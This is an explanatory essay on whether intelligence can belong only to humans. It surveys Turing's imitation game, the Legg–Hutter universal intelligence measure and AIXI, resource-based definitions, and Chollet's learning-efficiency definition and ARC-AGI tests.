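# Can intelligence be exclusive to humans? Definitions of intelligence and the argument that machines can surpass us

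## What it would mean for intelligence to belong only to humans

Philosophers have long asked whether only humans are intelligent, and since the first electronic computers the question has extended to machines. Intelligence, loosely, is what people use when they reason, learn, plan and solve problems that are new to them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on a much more precise definition, and the answer depends a good deal on which one is used. Some definitions easily include a crow or a computer, while others exclude them regardless of what they can do.

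Machines could be more intelligent than humans only if they can be intelligent at all, so the question of exclusivity comes first. Many AI researchers now treat whether machines could surpass us as a practical question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and discusses what might follow it.

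### Three claims in one sentence

"Only humans are intelligent" can mean that being human is part of the definition of "intelligent", so an intelligent machine is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. It can also mean that humans happen to be the only intelligent things that exist now. Or it can mean that nothing but a human could ever be intelligent, no matter what people build or breed.

The claim that the word "intelligence" applies only to humans by definition is probably false, judging by how people use the word. Biologists run experiments to find out whether octopuses are intelligent, which would be pointless if the definition settled the answer, as it does for whether bachelors have wives. Readers of science fiction also understand stories about intelligent aliens without thinking the word has been misused. No machine, however able, can refute the claim, because its defenders can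 always refuse to call the machine intelligent. They can still propose restricting the word to humans as a new rule, but that rule would not settle what machines can do.

A single intelligent nonhuman would disprove the claim that only humans are intelligent today. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that current AI systems are such a counterexample. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted their conclusion in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence." Someone who thinks that intelligence requires more than performance can accept all their evidence and still deny that these systems are intelligent.

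The claim that only humans can be intelligent is false if a non-human intelligence is possible, even if none exists. An actual one would also refute the claim, since whatever exists is possible. But if every machine so far turned out to be unintelligent, that would not prove the claim, because an intelligent machine might still be possible. Defenders of the claim therefore have to name something that intelligence requires and that no non-human can have.

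### What a system can do and what it is

Definitions of intelligence differ over whether it requires a certain inner nature, such as understanding, life or a rational soul. On a *capacity definition*, a system is intelligent because of what it can do, however it does it. On a *constitutive definition*, it also needs the right inner nature. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) gives a constitutive definition that grounds intelligence in "existential conditions" and not in performance. The best-known argument for this kind of definition is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about handling symbols without understanding them.

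Consciousness is a separate matter unless a definition makes it part of intelligence. To be conscious is to have experiences. Philosophers often say that there is something it is like to be a bat and nothing it is like to be a rock. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Thomas Metcalf gives the example of a thermostat, which reacts to a falling temperature without feeling cold. A machine might likewise outdo every human scientist and feel nothing. On a capacity definition, this lack of feeling would not count against its intelligence.

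### A test for quarrels over a word

Two people can argue for a long time when they disagree only about a word's definition. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), called the method of elimination. The two people stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, their disagreement is real, and they can argue about that sentence instead. Otherwise, the dispute was almost certainly about the word. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they no longer disagree once they stop using the word "planet".

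Suppose Ana calls a theorem-proving program intelligent and Ben denies it. They then try to state their disagreement without the words "intelligent", "smart" or "clever". They agree that the program finds correct proofs, that it is not alive and that it feels nothing. If they keep agreeing like this, they disagree only about a word. Chalmers would let them keep two senses of it, so that the program is intelligent₁ (it can do certain things) but not intelligent₂ (it can do them and is alive). But if Ben predicts that the program will fail on any problem unlike those in its training, and Ana predicts that it will succeed, they disagree about the program, and an experiment can settle it. Ben may instead hold that no silicon device could understand a proof. That looks like a real disagreement too, though they may have to repeat the procedure with the word "understand".

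Chalmers described limits to the method. Some concepts may be so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without the word. "Intelligent" does not seem to be one of these, since Ana and Ben still had plenty to say without it. A dispute over a word can also matter when a law or a contract contains the word, or when the word carries praise or blame, and "intelligent" carries praise.

### Turing's replacement for the question

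The mathematician Alan Turing had made a similar move sixty years earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. Turing reasoned that if common usage fixed the meaning of "think", the question would have to be settled by a Gallup poll, which he found absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the other part to a man, making the game a contest between machine and human.

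The typed answers hide voice and body, so only intellectual abilities count. Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover nearly any subject, and his samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with some 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Researchers have since run such trials on language models.

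Turing admitted that the imitation game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it doesn't matter if a machine does play well. Success is therefore some evidence of intelligence, while failure is weak evidence against it. The game also can't measure ability above the human level. Turing noted that a machine with perfect arithmetic would have to make deliberate mistakes to win, so the game is of little use for finding out whether a machine has surpassed us.

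### Why one kind of machine is enough

Turing restricted the machines in his imitation game to digital computers. His reason for thinking this a mild restriction matters more than the game itself to whether intelligence can belong only to humans.

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that one can follow without insight. A function pairs each input with an output, and it is a *computable function* if some algorithm always finds the output, as with addition. Turing pictured a human clerk who works from a book of rules, has no authority to depart from them and has unlimited paper. In a digital computer, a store replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control keeps them in the right order. Because the rules are in the store, an engineer can give the machine a new job by changing the rules without changing the hardware.

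The rules can even describe another machine. Turing's example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. A table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions. A computer with that table in its memory can mimic the wheel exactly, and with enough storage and speed it can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory.

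A new kind of computation therefore requires a new program, not a new kind of machine or a particular material. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design he never completed, would have been universal even though it ran on wheels and cards. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is "only a very superficial similarity". None of this shows that a brain is a digital computer. Turing said that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but he thought a computer could still give the right sort of answers.

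Because some functions are not computable, any computing machine will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them, as Turing showed in 1937. Some people took this as proof of a power that only humans have. Turing replied that nobody had shown humans to be free of similar limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them at once.

### Three objections and what they defend

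Turing described the theological objection as the view that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. This view makes intelligence exclusive to humans by defining thinking as something only a soul can do. Turing rejected all of it but replied in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and likewise to a machine. If Turing is right, then even if thinking requires a soul, intelligence is exclusive to humans only because God has chosen to make it so. His reply will not persuade someone who thinks that a rational soul and a human body belong together by nature.

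The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought consolation was a more fitting response than refutation. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior, and best of all *necessarily* superior, because then we are in no danger of losing our commanding position. This explains why people claim that machines cannot be intelligent, when it would be easier to defend the claim that they are not intelligent now.

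In her 1842 memoir on Babbage's machine, Ada Lovelace objected that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, read this as a remark about the evidence she had, not a proof about all machines. He argued that if some discrete-state machine can originate something, a universal one with enough storage and speed can mimic it. He added that machines often surprised him, and that knowing the rules does not mean seeing all their consequences at once. He also proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, and expected that the teacher would often know little about what went on inside. Modern systems learn in roughly this sense, and the claim that a machine can never do anything really new has become harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues list mathematics that AI systems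 have produced, including a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups.

Turing suspected that many such objections rested on a bad induction. People have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

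### From narrow skill to superintelligence

Turing hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Machines first did this in individual fields. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero later mastered chess, shogi and Go. These systems have narrow competence, whereas general intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, though authors disagree on how many and which. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly every cognitive task a human can.

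The phrase "nearly every" is a problem because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party claiming success often chooses it. The same paper also gives a practical defence of the phrase, which is that demanding further generality can look like metaphysics if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, although some empirical disputes remain.

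The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The standard definition is his 2014 one, an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). Both definitions concern what a system can do, and Bostrom left open what it consists of and whether it has experiences. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at large organisations of humans, whereas Bostrom compared a superintelligence with individual brains.

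### The argument that machines can surpass us

The case for machine superiority has four premises:

1. Intelligence is a capacity: a system has it because of what it can do.
2. That capacity does not depend on biological material.
3. Humans are not at its upper limit.
4. Machines have advantages that would carry them past the human level.

If all four are true, machines can be more intelligent than humans. It does not follow that they will be, or when.

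Someone with a constitutive definition will reject the first premise. In *The Singularity*, an analysis of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) answered such opponents by stipulating that intelligence be measured wholly by behaviour. He reasoned that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly" intelligent. This is reasonable as long as "intelligence" has the same behavioural meaning in the conclusion.

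The first two premises together refute the claim that only humans *could* be intelligent, but they do not show that anything could be more intelligent than us. If humans were already as intelligent as anything can be, machines might match us but could not surpass us. Chalmers considered both this possibility and the possibility that human intelligence is a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, and found neither very plausible in advance. Even if greater intelligence is possible, machines need some way to reach it, so the argument needs its last premise.

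The argument can also fail when each premise looks true, if a word changes meaning between premises. For example, someone might define intelligence as success across many kinds of task, then support the last premise by citing how fast a processor multiplies, which is only one kind of task. The meaning of "machine" can also change. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answered that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. This would preserve the premise about biological material, but such systems might lack the advantages of digital computers, so the last premise would need a new defence.

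Finally, the argument assumes that we can compare the intelligence of very different systems. Chalmers granted that this is open to doubt, and showed how to restate his own argument using specific cognitive capacities, such as programming ability, in place of intelligence. The argument here can be restated in the same way, but its conclusion would then be only that machines can exceed us in particular capacities. Concluding that they can reach superintelligence would require a further argument.

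## Intelligence as success across many environments

Under some capacity definitions, a system is intelligent to the extent that it succeeds in reaching its goals in many different situations. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked out the most precise version, and they began by gathering other people's definitions. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71, including their own. Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

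The collected definitions vary a lot. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Edwin Boring called it whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter nevertheless found that most of the definitions describe an agent dealing with its surroundings, tie intelligence to success at some goal, and stress adapting to new goals and surroundings. They combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

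A few of the definitions refer to living things, which this core leaves out. Walter Bingham wrote in 1937 of the ability "of an organism" to solve new problems, and another psychologist called intelligence a biological mechanism. Read literally, these definitions exclude machines, but Bingham may have written "organism" because organisms were the only problem solvers he knew of. Legg and Hutter granted that no definition is objectively correct. Their collection shows that their own definition is close to what many experts mean, but not that a machine could meet every expert's definition.

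Legg and Hutter also argued, in their earlier paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), that even people who define intelligence differently should agree that a flexible ability to succeed at many problems is a central aim for anyone building more useful machines.

### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed this informal definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that does not assume any particular senses, goals or hardware, whether silicon or neurons. An IQ score would not work because it ranks a person against other people, and the population of machines keeps changing.

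They pictured an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In their example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The reward takes the place of instructions, as a treat does in training a dog, so the agent does not need to understand language.

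The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: any rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
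- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

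The environments in E can still behave randomly, as coins do, because only the probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter argued that this requirement excludes nothing known to physics. They also capped the total reward in each environment, because which of two agents does better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. With the cap, Legg and Hutter did not have to choose one weighting of the future for all cases, since each environment's own schedule of rewards determines it.

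The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string needs a long one. Intelligence tests also rely on this preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58.

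Following the simplest pattern can still end badly. Legg and Hutter imagined a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who says "no" would survive by luck. The player who says "yes" still does better on average across many environments, because games without the shooting are simpler and get more weight in the average.

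### A small example

Take just three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents, X and Y.

| Environment | Weight | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

X scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. Y scores 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4875, so X is slightly more intelligent on this measure, although Y does much better in two of the three environments. If C instead has the weight 0.5 and A has 0.125, Y leads by 0.7125 to 0.2625, even though neither agent has changed.

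Legg and Hutter could not calculate any agent's actual score, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every case, but they could rank some simple agents by reasoning. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that tracks which actions have brought rewards after each observation does better in nearly every environment. An agent that also remembers its previous move can succeed in environments that reward alternating between "up" and "down". One that looks two steps ahead will climb a playground slide for the larger reward at the end, while a short-sighted agent rests at the bottom. Deep Blue ranks below even the simplest of these learners, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

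Legg and Hutter did not know how high humans' universal intelligence is. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They thought it possible that a human's universal intelligence is not that high compared with that of some machine-learning algorithms.

### AIXI and the human place on the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment and starts with the same weights as the formula. After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments that made that observation more likely. It then works out the expected reward of every course of action and takes the first step of the best one. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI scores highest by definition.

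No computer can run AIXI, because it would need the Kolmogorov complexities, which can't be computed. The measure is still relevant to whether machines can surpass us, because a human can also be described as a rule for choosing actions, and so has a score on the same scale. Nothing in the formula makes the human score special or the maximum.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no computable agent matches AIXI's score exactly but that computable agents can come as close to it as one likes. If human behaviour is computable, some program would therefore outscore any given human. The proof shows only that such a program exists mathematically, and gives no reason to think that anyone can build a machine that scores that high. The program it uses is a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to a fixed number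 of steps. With ten possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and nobody has a method for filling it in.

Legg and Hutter also described possible evidence for the other side. They thought that if someone found an upper limit on the scores of feasible machines, and humans scored above it, this would prove that something incomputable in humans helps them perform. They knew of no such limit.

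The giant table is also like the machine in a well-known objection by the philosopher Ned Block. His imagined machine passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in an enormous list, and he argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answered that they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results if it can solve a huge range of problems. Their answer is consistent, but it assumes a capacity definition of intelligence, which Block's argument was meant to challenge.

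### The score depends on the reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. One machine can simulate another by running a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines never adds more than that length to any complexity. For many purposes, an extra 20 bits are negligible when the shortest program has billions, but in the formula they divide an environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that switching reference machines can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

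Leike and Hutter showed how bad it can get with a construction they called the *dogmatic prior*:

1. Pick any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. It can be as silly as "do nothing".
2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. The first time the agent departs from the policy, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever.
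3. Choose a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program. The trap then gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets only ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.
4. Let AIXI use this machine. While it follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can count against the trap. The odds stay at 100 to 1 in the trap's favour.
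5. Compare its options. Departing from the policy brings nothing with a probability of about 0.99 and at most the maximum reward of 1 otherwise, so it is worth just under 0.01. Following the policy is better whenever that promises more than 0.01.

This AIXI does nothing as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing. It never explores, so it never learns that the trap isn't there.

If the policy in the first step is terrible, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. Leike and Hutter titled this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever, AIXI scores almost 0 and agents that start differently score almost 1. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores nearly the maximum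 on some reference machine. Hutter, who had invented AIXI and co-authored the measure, concluded with Leike that the score is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves called them unnatural, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by giving each universal machine a probability based on how briefly other machines can imitate it, but the probabilities never settle on a stable answer. Another proposal allows only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. Even the rigged machine above also needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one's programs.

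Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in every computable environment, so a machine cannot outscore humans under every choice of weights. For any two agents that at some point act differently, there is a computable environment that leads them to that point and then rewards the first agent forever and gives the second nothing. Neither a chess champion nor AIXI can therefore beat a rock in every computable environment. Any claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another needs a choice of weights, and that choice has to come from outside the formula.

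### Testing real programs

How much this matters in practice depends on whether ordinary reference machines give sensible rankings. To find out, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test called the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so this sampling gives simpler environments more weight without requiring anyone to compute Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that ran too long, and ran each remaining program a second time with its rewards reversed so that an agent acting at random scores 0.

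They tested six agents. With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did relatively worse in shorter runs because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving it more time to plan raised its score. Small changes to the reference machine, such as adding symbols to its tape, had little effect on the results.

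This is mild evidence that a simple reference machine yields reasonable rankings, at least for simple agents. Legg and Veness called it a single data point, though they were encouraged that BF was the first machine they had tried. They also judged the rankings against their own prior opinion of the agents. That standard can't be used to compare a human with a very different machine, because people disagree in advance about the right answer.

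Legg and Veness, who did not test humans, discussed a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than basic Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. They suspected that this was because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. Their explanation is plausible, but a defender of human superiority could explain away any such result in the same way, and the formula doesn't determine which environments are fair.

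Legg and Veness suggested how to choose a reference machine. One resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. One resembling the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, would give each challenge roughly the weight it has in life. A score based on that reference machine would be more relevant to whether machines can surpass us in the real world, but it would no longer be neutral between all possible worlds, and the reference machine would be much harder to build.

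### Should simple environments count for more?

Alexander (2019) objected in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Only finitely many environments fall below any given limit on complexity, so almost all have a complexity above 100 bits. Yet the environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score.

The bias toward "simple" environments is real, but the word is misleading. Many of the programs Legg and Veness sampled already seemed incomprehensible to them at about 30 symbols, which is roughly 100 bits at three or four bits per symbol. Different weights can change which environments dominate, but they can't avoid the problem entirely, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, some finite group of environments must carry nearly all of it.

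Alexander's alternative drops the weighted sum and treats environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents gets more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Because there are infinitely many voters, he used an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical rule that determines which sets of voters count as a winning bloc. This gives consistent rankings, but different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and logicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of the kind he needs. Alexander presented the method as a way to study the structure of such comparisons and warned against applying it to human beings.

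The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) rejected the appeal to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that they knew of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They granted that simplicity can matter for practical reasons, such as the amount of computation required. But people differ over what counts as simple, and simple and complex things exist side by side in nature.

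They also pointed out that averaging with a set of probabilities is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty. The *maximin* criterion picks the option whose worst case is best. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Neither uses weights, and both reverse the result in the small example above. Y wins by maximin because its worst result is 0.3, while X's is 0.2. Y also wins by minimax regret because it falls short of X by at most 0.6, while X falls short of Y by as much as 0.7.

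Legg and Hutter could reply that their weights are not a forecast about the world. They wanted a test that rewards agents, on average, for using Occam's razor correctly, which they regarded as part of being intelligent. This answers the complaint about likelihood, but it makes a preference for simplicity part of the definition of intelligence. An agent that did brilliantly in complicated environments and poorly in simple ones would therefore get a low score, yet a person could reasonably call it intelligent, especially if it lived in a complicated world.

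### Dividing by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a related definition that also takes into account the resources an agent uses. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he described a way to quantify how well an agent gets what it wants. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then counts those at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller their share of all possible outcomes, the more *optimization power* the agent has shown. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), he argued that measuring intelligence requires dividing this power by the resources used, or accounting for the work that earlier optimization had already put into the system.

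Luke Muehlhauser explained the reason for dividing by resources in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011). With ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, Muehlhauser could achieve many more goals in many more environments, but he doubted that anyone would call him more intelligent. The word "cross-domain" in the phrase excludes narrow skill. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, adopted the phrase as its working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), while admitting that it was imprecise. MIRI suggested making it more precise by fixing a standard set of preferences and environments and giving more weight to the ones people care about, such as doing science.

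Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions that mention limited resources, and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that the definition doesn't need to mention limits if every real agent has them, and that if a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not seem more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

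Whether a machine counts as surpassing us can depend on whether we measure intelligence by success alone or by success per unit of resources. Suppose a machine earns 0.8 across some set of environments using 1,000 units of energy, and a human earns 0.4 using one unit. The machine is ahead by two to one on success alone, but the human is ahead by 500 to one per unit of energy. The result also depends on which resource we count, since the machine might use more energy but less time. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) noted that what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals. By Chalmers's test, two people who agree on all these figures but still argue over which of the two is "more intelligent" are arguing about a word. Success is more relevant to what a powerful machine could do, while efficiency affects how many such machines people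 could run.

Legg and Hutter's measure accounts for how efficiently an agent learns from experience, but not for how much computation it uses. An agent that needs a lot of experience to learn misses rewards along the way, so fast learners score higher.

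## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's score does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent whose programmer wrote in all the right answers would score at least as high as one that had to work them out. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this leaves out the most important part. He pointed out that engineers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough training data. The skill is then weak evidence of how the system would handle a task its makers had not planned for.

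Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would have helped with many other things. A chess program can play as well without those abilities. AI researchers often complain that whenever a machine masters a task, critics decide that the task never required intelligence. Chollet replied that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, because the intelligence behind a chess program was that of the people who worked out how to write it.

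He therefore defined intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where the skills are valuable and the tasks involve uncertainty. He offered this as a useful definition, not the only correct one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

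### The formula

In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over many tasks and courses of training. Chollet used tasks that matter to humans, rather than every computable environment, because he thought human intelligence was specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

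The last three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Each is a fraction of the length of the *solution*, the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- *Priors* are what the system has before training. They are the fraction of the solution that the untrained system already supplies. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If a fast learner has all it needs after ten steps, 90 more steps of the same material add nothing to its experience. For a slow learner that needs all 100, all 100 count.
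- *Generalization difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that is still missing, given the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program already works well enough on new cases.

Chollet gave an example of generalization in which a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", which fails if the next number, −0.1, turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concluded that a system needs more than the shortest summary of past data to be ready for an uncertain future.

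Nobody can compute these fractions or Legg and Hutter's score exactly, but the formula clarifies the earlier dispute about Ned Block's lookup machine. That machine has all its answers before training, so its generalization difficulty is zero and so is its score. Chollet's definition still treats intelligence as a capacity, in this case the capacity to learn, so it excludes the machine without requiring understanding or any other inner nature.

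### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two systems, Fast and Slow, learn to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous with 90% accuracy. Fast needs 10 examples and Slow needs 10,000. Both start with 0.1 of the solution, each example offers another 0.04, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5.

- Fast: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9
- Slow: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 400) ≈ 0.0011

Slow's experience adds up to 400 times the whole solution because Slow misses most of what it could learn from each example, so the same information keeps counting as new. On this task Fast is about 800 times as intelligent as Slow, although they would score the same on a test of their final skill.

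A system that needs few examples can also score low if its designers built in most of the solution. Suppose Fast's designers had built in 0.95 of the solution, so that its ten examples supplied only 0.04 and the generalization difficulty was 0.01. Its score would then be 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.009, a hundredth of what it was before.

### Wang's definition

The AI researcher Pei Wang has long defended a related view. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited memory and processing power, and must respond in time and handle tasks nobody prepared it for. By this definition, a program that sorts a list by a guaranteed method needs no intelligence, because the method is sufficient and there is enough time to finish.

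Wang and Chollet both define intelligence by the ability to adapt, not by skills already acquired, but they treat resources differently. Chollet left computation, time and energy out of his main formula, though he said one could add them. A system that learned a game from three examples but needed a century of computation could therefore score very well on his measure, while Wang would object that it had not adapted within realistic limits. AIXI, which needs unlimited computation, is not intelligent in Wang's sense. Wang also did not tie intelligence to tasks that matter to humans, and his definition includes no score.

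### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his definition along with a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be "fill every closed shape with yellow". The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks involve no words or cultural symbols and assume only knowledge that Chollet, following developmental psychologists, took to be innate: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and a few basics of numbers and geometry. This is meant to keep priors similar for people and machines.

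The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps, and its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

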